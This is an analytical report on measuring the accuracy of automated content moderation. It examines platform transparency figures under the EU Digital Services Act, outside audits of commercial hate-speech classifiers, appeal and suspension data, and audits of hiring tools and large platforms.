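For TikTok, this share is 0.082 / (0.062 + 0.023), or about 96%. A random sample of TikTok videos would not contain so many violations, so the company probably scored its software on videos that a person or system had already flagged as suspicious. Recall measured on such a sample leaves out the violating videos that went unnoticed, which are the ones it should reveal. The same applies to X and Pinterest. The percentages are approximate because platforms that combined several classifiers' results could get a somewhat different share.

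Facebook and Instagram's lower recall may reflect a more realistic test rather than worse software. Their figures are consistent with a sample in which violating posts are as rare as in real use, which gives a classifier far more chances to miss something.

Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, which cannot all be correct for the same cases under the standard definitions. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 0.90 on any test set. If the three figures were averages over the same group of classifiers or countries, the average accuracy would still have to be at least 0.89. Snapchat must have used different cases for different metrics, meant something else by "accuracy", or made a mistake.

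YouTube's recall of 0.0015 would mean that its software catches three in every 2,000 violating items. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of its report, which lists 30 million decisions about user content that YouTube took on its own initiative. If software alone made only a third of them, and 86% of those were right, that recall would imply 5.8 billion violating items in six months, or 12 for each of YouTube's 479 million users in the EU. YouTube may have compared a small part of its automated removals with all violating content. It also gave ranges instead of single values in this part of its report, according to Trujillo and colleagues. Neither YouTube's figure nor X's 0.987 is good evidence of how well the platform's software works.

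The table therefore can't serve as a ranking.

### Two reports of the same decisions

Platforms also report their moderation to the EU through a public database. Whenever they restrict a post or account, they must submit a short record of the decision, called a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) pointed out that the new report templates use the same categories as the database, so anyone can now check the reports against it.

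Trujillo and colleagues did so and found large mismatches. The table shows decisions that platforms made on their own initiative, under their own rules, in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
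| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the numbers of decisions in the platform's own report and in the database are within about 10% of each other, but YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many decisions in its report as in the database. For actions that followed a notice of illegal content, Snapchat reported more in the database (1.76 million) than in its report (2,961).

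The platforms' reports and database records also differ on the use of automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no database records as fully automated. X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, yet it supposedly handled practically all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

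The EU's templates require accuracy figures by language because software may work worse in languages with fewer speakers, and figures by country can hide that. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of its content, which is reasonable for an app built around photographs.

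*From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's data under the DSA, treats such inconsistencies as possible signs of misreporting or poor governance. Trujillo and colleagues suggest a more innocent cause, at least for X, whose reports were among the best but whose database records were the worst. They think separate teams probably prepare the two. A mismatch in the number of decisions does not show that an accuracy figure is wrong, but several platforms failed to count their decisions consistently, which is much easier than measuring recall.

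### How often Meta thinks it is wrong

Meta has published more about the content it removed by mistake than about the violations it missed. In January 2025, it announced that it would moderate less, including by waiting for users to report less serious violations instead of using software to search for them. It estimated then that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta was removing millions of items a day, so hundreds of thousands of those daily removals would have been mistakes. It had a reason to stress these mistakes, since they were its main argument for the change.

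Four months later, Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it put the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget noted in *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first figure.

The number of mistakes would have fallen even if the software had not become more precise because, as Social Media Today objected, a platform that removes much less will make fewer mistakes. Facebook's spam removals, for example, fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. If precision had stayed the same, wrongful spam removals would also have halved.

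Meta began publishing precision figures in late 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision has probably improved since December 2024, but the estimate from that month was too rough to show by how much.

The same 2025 announcement included a more flattering figure, that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and if a tenth of those removals were mistakes, they made up less than 0.1% of the total. But Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and an error rate of 0.1% on 200 billion items would mean 200 million wrongful removals.

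These precision figures are also lower than the 0.96 and 0.97 that Meta reported under the DSA for a period that included the same quarter. On Instagram, the DSA figure means 3% of removals were wrong, while the global one allows for up to 13%. Both may be right, because the DSA figures cover only automated tools in the EU, while the global ones include human reviewers' decisions. A journalist could therefore cite the higher figure to praise Instagram or the lower one to criticize it.

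Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method behind the global figures. Staff label samples of removed content, sometimes with a second or third person checking an item, and calculate a range that allows for sampling error. This is close to how an outside auditor would do it, except that Meta chooses the samples and the labelers. The measurement covers most but not all enforcement.

Quarterly averages can hide short failures. Meta reported that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period", but it gave no dates or numbers.

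There is less evidence on whether Meta now misses more violating content. Social Media Today inferred from a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying that users were seeing more of it. That inference is weak, because the proactive rate can fall without a change in recall. Prevalence is better evidence. Meta reported that prevalence had stayed much the same in most areas, although Engadget's headline highlighted rises in violent content and harassment.

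Prevalence depends on Meta's labels too. On Instagram, measured nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. If the AI that labels the samples misses the same posts as the AI that removes content, measured prevalence will be too low. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook. They may well have reduced it, but the change in measurement could account for some of the fall.

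### Borderline posts and the cost of measuring

Platforms have long argued that many moderation decisions have no clear right answer. In 2019 a group of experts commissioned by Facebook advised the company to publish precision and recall for its software and its reviewers. According to Davy, Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics, although it already used them internally.

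Two trained reviewers can disagree about whether a bitter joke is hate speech without either being simply mistaken. But a platform can report how much such cases affect its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 removed posts and agree that 880 broke the rules and 40 did not, but disagree about the other 80. Precision is 88% if all the disputed removals were wrong and 96% if all were right. Publishing both figures would tell users more than publishing neither. Meta has released precision figures, which also suggests that ambiguity never made publishing them impossible.

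The cost of labelling is a better objection, at least for recall. Wei and colleagues accept that requiring platforms to label a huge random sample could interfere disproportionately with their right to do business. They propose stratified sampling, the method from the earlier example of customers' emails. It estimated recall efficiently in their simulations, and they also applied it to part of Reddit. A platform can do this more easily than an outsider because its own classifiers can score every post.

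## What outsiders have measured in automated content moderation

Platforms rarely release a random sample of everything their software has judged, which outsiders would need to check the precision and recall that platforms report. Researchers have instead tested commercial moderation software on labeled posts, reported illegal posts to see whether platforms remove them, and studied appeals and suspended accounts. Each method reveals only some of the wrong decisions, which can come from the classifier, the written rule, a human reviewer or the appeal process.

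### Five commercial services

Many websites rent their moderation software, sending comments to a company's API, which scores how likely each one is to be hateful. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of these services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries. The audit used four public collections of English texts labeled as hateful or harmless. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. Much of the hate in SBIC and the partly AI-written ToxiGen is implicit and uses no slurs. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the share of hateful texts that the service missed.

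| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% |

No service did well on all four collections. OpenAI's 33% for ToxiGen is doubtful. Half of those texts were hateful, and the paper also gives an accuracy of 70%, which would mean the service missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

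Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had reported an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 for its Perspective system. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw had published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's claim held for the kind of text it had worked with, and distribution shift probably explains much of the drop elsewhere.

These errors come from the classifier or the threshold, since the test involved no human reviewers or appeals. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen but usually scored them higher than the benign ones (an AUROC of 0.83), so a lower threshold would have caught many more. Customers have to choose that threshold, often with little guidance, though Jigsaw gives some advice and discourages full automation. Google tells customers, "You should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy."

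### Identity terms and reclaimed slurs

The services were most accurate on texts about women and often much worse on texts about Jewish, disabled or LGBTQIA+ people. In one set of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385. Half of the 400 were harmless, so the service wrongly flagged at least 185 texts.

The researchers tested whether the name of a group affected the score by changing only that name. "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 on average across the services, and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42. Replacing "straight" with "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24. Terms for Latino people often scored lower than terms for white people, so the bias did not affect every minority.

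Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 false positives. Depending on the service, 6% to 9% were counter-speech, which criticizes hate and often quotes it, and up to 10% were reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility. These percentages are shares of each service's false positives, so they don't show how often it wrongly flags such posts. The researchers judged that 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives were hateful after all, so some of the errors were in the ground-truth labels.

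Newer moderation systems use language models, and some let the customer write the policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four models built for moderation, four general-purpose models and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labeled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For the slur against Black people, nearly all scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than all but two of the setups.

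WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it mainly to screen chatbot conversations. The test was also harder for the software than for the people, who were told to assume that the author belonged to the group. A moderator can't determine that from the text alone. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are far behind the best models of late 2026.

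Comparing each model's decisions with its written policy helps show whether an error comes from the model or the policy. The policy for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur does neither, so flagging it is the model's error. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma lists racial slurs as a violation, so the same error comes partly from the policy. When Chance and Chang added an exemption for reclaimed language, ShieldGemma's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, which makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

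### Rare posts and smaller languages

A test set that is half hateful and half harmless contains a far larger share of hateful posts than a real social network does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started with all 375 million public tweets posted on Twitter (now X) during 24 hours in September 2022. They drew samples in eight languages and from four mainly English-speaking countries. Trained annotators, all native speakers, labeled 540,000 tweets. On average, 0.29% were hateful.

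As with the plate readers, precision falls sharply when true cases are rare. Amazon's service had a precision of about 92% on Civil Comments. With the same error rates on a site where 0.29% of posts are hateful, its precision would be about 3%.

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, several open models and GPT-5.1 on the tweets and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The classifiers often mistook rude tweets for hateful ones, and human labelers agreed only moderately on the distinction. Results were particularly poor for non-European languages.

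The scores were more useful for choosing which tweets people should review. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores contained about half of the hateful ones. A reviewer reading only that 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample.

There is less evidence for languages with few labeled examples. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites AfriHate, a project that had native speakers label abusive posts in 15 African languages and found that performance depended heavily on the language. According to *Think Outside the Data* (2025), technology companies have repeatedly failed to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili and have also wrongly removed Tamil news articles as dangerous speech.

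A shortage of suitable data probably explains part of the gap, because smaller classifiers built for local speech can do well. *LionGuard 2* (2025) follows an earlier classifier from the same team that outperformed moderators based on language models on Singapore's mixture of languages. OpenAI reports up to sixfold gains across 40 languages for its moderation model, but *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025), which promotes a competing product, notes that Moroccan Arabic is unsupported and untested.

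### Do platforms remove what they should?

Five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues checked which were still online. About 20% of the hateful ones were gone, including any their authors had deleted. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of them. After the researchers allowed for other differences, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. Elon Musk bought Twitter during those five months, but the researchers attribute most of the result to the earlier management.

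The researchers blame staffing more than software. In their simulation, the reported number of moderators, reading the highest-ranked tweets first, would have reduced users' exposure to hate by about a quarter. Reducing it by 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. These estimates cover only text on Twitter in 2022.

In *Rights without reach*, HateAid, a German organization that supports people who face abuse online, tested how five platforms respond to reported posts. Its staff reported 301 posts between April 2024 and July 2025, after lawyers had first judged each one very likely to be illegal. If a platform refused to remove a post, HateAid often used the platform's internal complaint process.

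| Platform | Removed after a report, 2024 | Removed after a report, 2025 | Successful complaints, 2024 | Successful complaints, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 38% | 6% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% | 19% | 0% |
| X | about 67% | about 67% | 18% | 21% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | none possible for comments | none possible for comments |
| All five | 44% | 47% | 24% | 7% |

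HateAid does not consider the results representative. The 301 posts average about 30 per platform per year, so chance could move a removal rate by about 17 percentage points in either direction. The fall in successful complaints across all five platforms is stronger evidence than most changes on individual platforms.

X's high removal rate is also difficult to interpret, because HateAid reported only posts it considered illegal. A platform that removed every reported post would score 100%. Measuring wrongful removals would require reporting some harmless posts, which would waste moderators' time and could silence the people who wrote them.

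The failures could come from several steps after the report. Meta relaxed its own rules on hateful content in January 2025. That should not have affected illegal posts, but HateAid found that posts similar to ones Meta had removed in 2024 now stayed up. Reviewers may have been applying the company's rules instead of the law. The reporting process can also discourage people, since reporting an illegal threat on Facebook took at least 15 clicks, compared with five for reporting it as a breach of Facebook's rules.

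Platforms give different accounts of who makes these decisions. Meta's transparency reports describe manual assessment. TikTok says that software first checks a report against the company's own guidelines, and that a person considers the law only if the software finds no violation. X says humans oversee every report. HateAid suspects more automation than the platforms describe, because TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 62% of the reports it handled in 2024, and X decided 30% of its reports in under ten minutes. The timing suggests automation, but a system that releases decisions in batches could produce TikTok's 30-minute pattern even if people had made them.

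TikTok had particular trouble with "algospeak", in which users replace letters with symbols or emojis to get past filters. In 2024 it left 71% of reports about such posts undecided for at least three months. The classifier may miss the disguised words, but a human reviewer could usually read them once someone has reported the post.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeals provide far more cases than any outside test. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The share of all decisions that are wrong may differ from 30%, because users choose which decisions to appeal. The next table shows two invented platforms with the same numbers of removals, appeals and reversals. Both platforms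 reverse every wrong removal that users appeal and uphold every correct one.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 3,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong removals appealed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correct removals appealed | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 30% |
| Actual error rate | 3% | 40% |

On Platform A, half of the users whose content was wrongly removed appeal, but very few of those whose content was rightly removed do. On Platform B, most users whose content was wrongly removed don't appeal, while spammers appeal whenever they can. With no information about the 95,000 unappealed removals, an outsider can say only that the error rate is between 1.5% and 96.5%. The uncertainty is even greater if the appeal process makes mistakes. A random sample of the unappealed removals would narrow the range, but only platforms can draw one.

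If the second decisions were right, the reversals therefore show that nearly 50 million original decisions were mistakes, but they do not show how common mistakes were. The reversal rate could rise because moderation got worse or because the appeal process became fairer.

### Appeals Centre Europe

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, received over 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. It judges whether a platform followed its own rules, not whether the rules are good, so its reversals concern how the classifier or the reviewer applied them.

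| Type of dispute | Reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hate speech that stayed up | 1,433 | 70% |
| All reported content that stayed up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |

For reported hate speech, the Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's. As with the earlier figures, these are not error rates, because the disputes are not a random sample of decisions. Three campaign groups supplied more than 1,000 of the disputes about content that stayed up, and such experienced groups can pick out clear violations. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed.

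The direction of the errors varied by subject. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under rules on restricted goods, but none of 19 decisions to leave such content up. For misinformation, it agreed with the platform in 69% of the disputes about posts that stayed up. Platforms may therefore be removing too much of one kind of content and too little of another, and an average over all disputes would not show this.

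Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, attributes many failures to weak review of context, limited language expertise and users' tricks for evading filters, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. Either software or people could be responsible for the first two, and the Centre can't tell which because it sees only the final decision.

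If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre can decide in the user's favour by default, and it did so 7,378 times. Counting these decisions as ordinary wins for users would raise the Centre's overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%, even though nobody had reviewed the content to assess whether the platforms were right.

The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but received the content in fewer than 150. Its 35% reversal rate is therefore weak evidence about the disputes for which it received no content, particularly if platforms find it easier to supply evidence when they have a strong case. Hughes told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational limitations". Some told the Centre they could not find the content. YouTube maintains that disputes about comments are outside the Digital Services Act.

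Even winning a dispute may not change anything, because the decisions are not binding. Of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. The platforms had rejected the rest or not responded.

### Suspended accounts

Complaints about mass wrongful suspensions became common in mid-2025. The BBC reported on people whom Instagram had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and Meta restored several accounts after reporters asked about them. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting Facebook groups but said it had no evidence of a wider problem.

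凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of an investigation by The New York Times, describes the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English online with her husband to nearly a million followers. In March, Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition asking for human review of appeals and more information about suspensions.

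Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer errors than human staff and find 10% more violations. He added that older AI tools had suspended all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This suggests the older classifiers made errors in those five cases, but it does not explain why Hanson's appeal failed. Readers cannot check the 13% figure without knowing the humans' error rate and who decided what counted as an error. If the figure refers to errors per decision, tools that handled 15% more decisions than the staff did would make about as many errors in total.

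Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that appeals against AI moderation decisions are often handled by more AI. A second model can correct the first one's mistakes, but not if both misread the same phrase or picture. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) relays the case of Jasmine Ault in Toronto, who lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026. Meta closed her appeal within minutes and never told her which rule she had broken. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, has also raised "due process concerns" about bans.

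Well-known users have sometimes gotten a clearer explanation. In autumn 2026 Meta restricted accounts belonging to Brazilian President Lula's campaign, the American protest coalition No Kings and a US Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, Meta blamed errors in its systems. Critics have accused Meta of censorship because its unexplained suspensions often affect queer and progressive accounts, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*. These cases cannot show whether Meta's suspensions are politically biased, because that would require comparing suspension rates for similar accounts with different views, and reporters tend to cover accounts whose owners can attract attention.

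Nobody outside Meta knows how many suspensions are wrong. The reported cases show that its classifiers and its appeal process can both fail for the same user, but those cases are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all suspensions.

### Automated reports of child abuse material

The most serious offense that moderation software can flag is sharing images of child sexual abuse. American platforms must report any such material they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes many of the reports to police abroad.

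| Police force | Reports received | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2020 | 4,192 | 852 (20%) confirmed as abuse material, 471 (11%) classed as false positives |
| Germany, 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 (52%) relevant under German criminal law |

Vendors' claims differ greatly from outsiders' measurements. Thorn, an American nonprofit that sells detection software, has said its classifier can find 80% of the abuse material in its test data with 99.9% precision. The European Commission repeated those figures in 2022 when it proposed a law that could require platforms to scan for such images.

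The police figures do not disprove Thorn's claim. Many automated reports come from matching files against known images, which is a different technique, and others begin with a user's complaint. Police may also consider a report irrelevant because the image is legal in their country, even if it breaks the platform's rules. The definition matters a great deal in the Irish figures, where more than two-thirds of the reports were neither confirmed nor classed as false positives.

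Thorn's claim could still be accurate for its test but misleading about scanning private messages. If half of the test images showed abuse, a precision of 99.9% and a recall of 80% would imply a false positive rate of about 0.08%. Suppose the same software scanned ten million private images, of which 100 showed abuse. It would find 80 of them and wrongly flag about 8,000 others, so only about 1% of the flagged images would show abuse. Human review before a report goes to the police could remove most of those false alarms, but reviewers would have to look at thousands of innocent people's private pictures.

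## Why disclosures and mandated audits often leave claims untested

Outside researchers usually have to test a system without its maker's data or help. A buyer can instead ask the vendor for its evidence, as American cities have tried, and a legislature can order an audit, as New York City and the European Union have tried.

### What vendors tell American cities

In 2023 a group of American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to share tools for buying and managing AI. It now has more than 600 public-sector members. The coalition asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. It keeps a public registry of completed forms.

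*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored each form on four subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (a substantive answer). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score for describing their training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

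The form also asks how the vendor measures performance and what level the product currently reaches. Twenty-one of the 39 FactSheets gave no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without a number. Other vendors gave figures that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat a vendor's test or compare two products on the same cases. Some vendors reported business benefits instead, such as a 70% to 90% reduction in the time needed to write reports.

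Vendors told researchers that anything they send to a government may become public under freedom of information laws and reach a competitor. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Many also build their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and do not know what data was used to train it. Others saw the disclosure form mainly as free advertising.

The first two reasons explain missing details about methods and training data better than they explain missing results. A company that sells a permit-checking tool built on GPT-4 can't describe GPT-4's training data. It could still run the tool on 500 old applications and report how many it got right, without revealing how the tool works. But a poor result could reduce the company's sales, while a vague answer carries little risk, because the coalition mainly checks that forms are complete. Some buyers don't press for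 results either. One city official told the researchers, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works."

Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that results under poor operating conditions "totally depend on the use case". A city could respond by describing its own use and asking for results from a similar one. Another vendor said that it manages bias through mandatory human review, and a city could ask who reviews and what they check. An official described a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products on the forms alone, and suggest that cities also use pilots, independent audits and the experience of other buyers.

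This is a reasonable use for the form, but the study did not measure whether such conversations produced better evidence. The conversations also require someone at the city who knows what to ask, and small local governments often lack that expertise.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

FactSheets are voluntary under the coalition's scheme, although some governments require one before they buy a system. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) lets employers use software that scores or screens job applicants only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law took effect in July 2023. The employer or the software's vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

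*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the required test. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 fails the usual test for hiring software, which comes from a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule.

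The law requires the employer to post a summary of the results on its website but sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit reports a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability. Like most audits of hiring software, it does not measure how well the chosen applicants do the job, so it does not test a vendor's claim to find the best candidates.

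When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's metrics, argues that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, but the 20 highest scorers could all be men, so an employer that interviews the top 20 would see no women. The paper found that the metric could also miss bias in real recruitment data.

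Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for published audits because they knew of no central register. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Such software often includes automated screening, but some of it may not be covered by the law.

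The shortage of audits does not prove that employers are breaking the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers a tool, so an outsider can't tell a violation from a lawful exemption. Some employers may also have stopped using the tools. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided them because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it.

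The published results look good. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that 96% of 386 impact ratios from 13 reports were above 0.8. But the published results may be better than average, because employers with bad results have the most reason to drop a tool or decide that the law does not cover it.

Missing demographic data can also hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If those were 50 men and 50 women, and the tool selected 35 of the men and 15 of the women, the true ratio would be about 0.71, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found enough missing data in practice that tools that appeared to satisfy the rule could often be violating it.

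An audit may not describe the employer's own applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules sometimes allow an auditor to use data from other employers that have the same tool. The rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes problems with the law's metrics and the reliability of the data, although its authors' company sells software for complying with the law.

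New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 potential cases. Employers that hide their tools completely are the least likely to be caught because, according to the comptroller's announcement (reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), the department had particular trouble when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

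The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not expand what they test.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit every year. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026. The audits check whether a company meets its duties under the DSA, so a good result for ChatGPT would not mean that its answers are accurate.

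*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) analyzed the rules and the first 19 audits. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, may not accept a fee that depends on the result, and may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, staff, premises and algorithms. Ernst & Young carried out nine of the 19 audits, Deloitte four and KPMG three.

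The auditor gives a separate opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each legal duty. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform then has a month to explain how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and proposes another way to comply.

A negative audit opinion under the Digital Services Act carries no fine, so the European Commission has to pursue its own case to impose one. AliExpress's first auditor found no outright breach but reached no verdict on 19 duties that the Commission was investigating. The Commission has since fined the company €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

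KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has a commercial interest in these audits, but its counts come from published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
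| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a platform is doing, because a late notification can produce the same overall result as a serious failure to protect children. A platform with 80 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one has a 99% chance of failing at least one.

Auditors also applied the grades inconsistently. In 2025 X had no negative opinion on any single duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations. Auditors gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion because of the same problem. Wikipedia passed all 77 of its duties in the first round but had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. This may be partly because its second-round opinions covered whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each opinion once for every duty in the article.

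### Checking procedures instead of accuracy

The DSA audits mostly test whether a platform has the required procedures and publishes the required figures. Some auditors sample individual moderation decisions, but usually to check whether the platform followed the right steps. A platform that wrongly removes a harmless joke can still follow those steps by notifying the user, stating its reasons and offering an appeal, all on time. Zornetta found little independent testing beyond the material platforms supplied.

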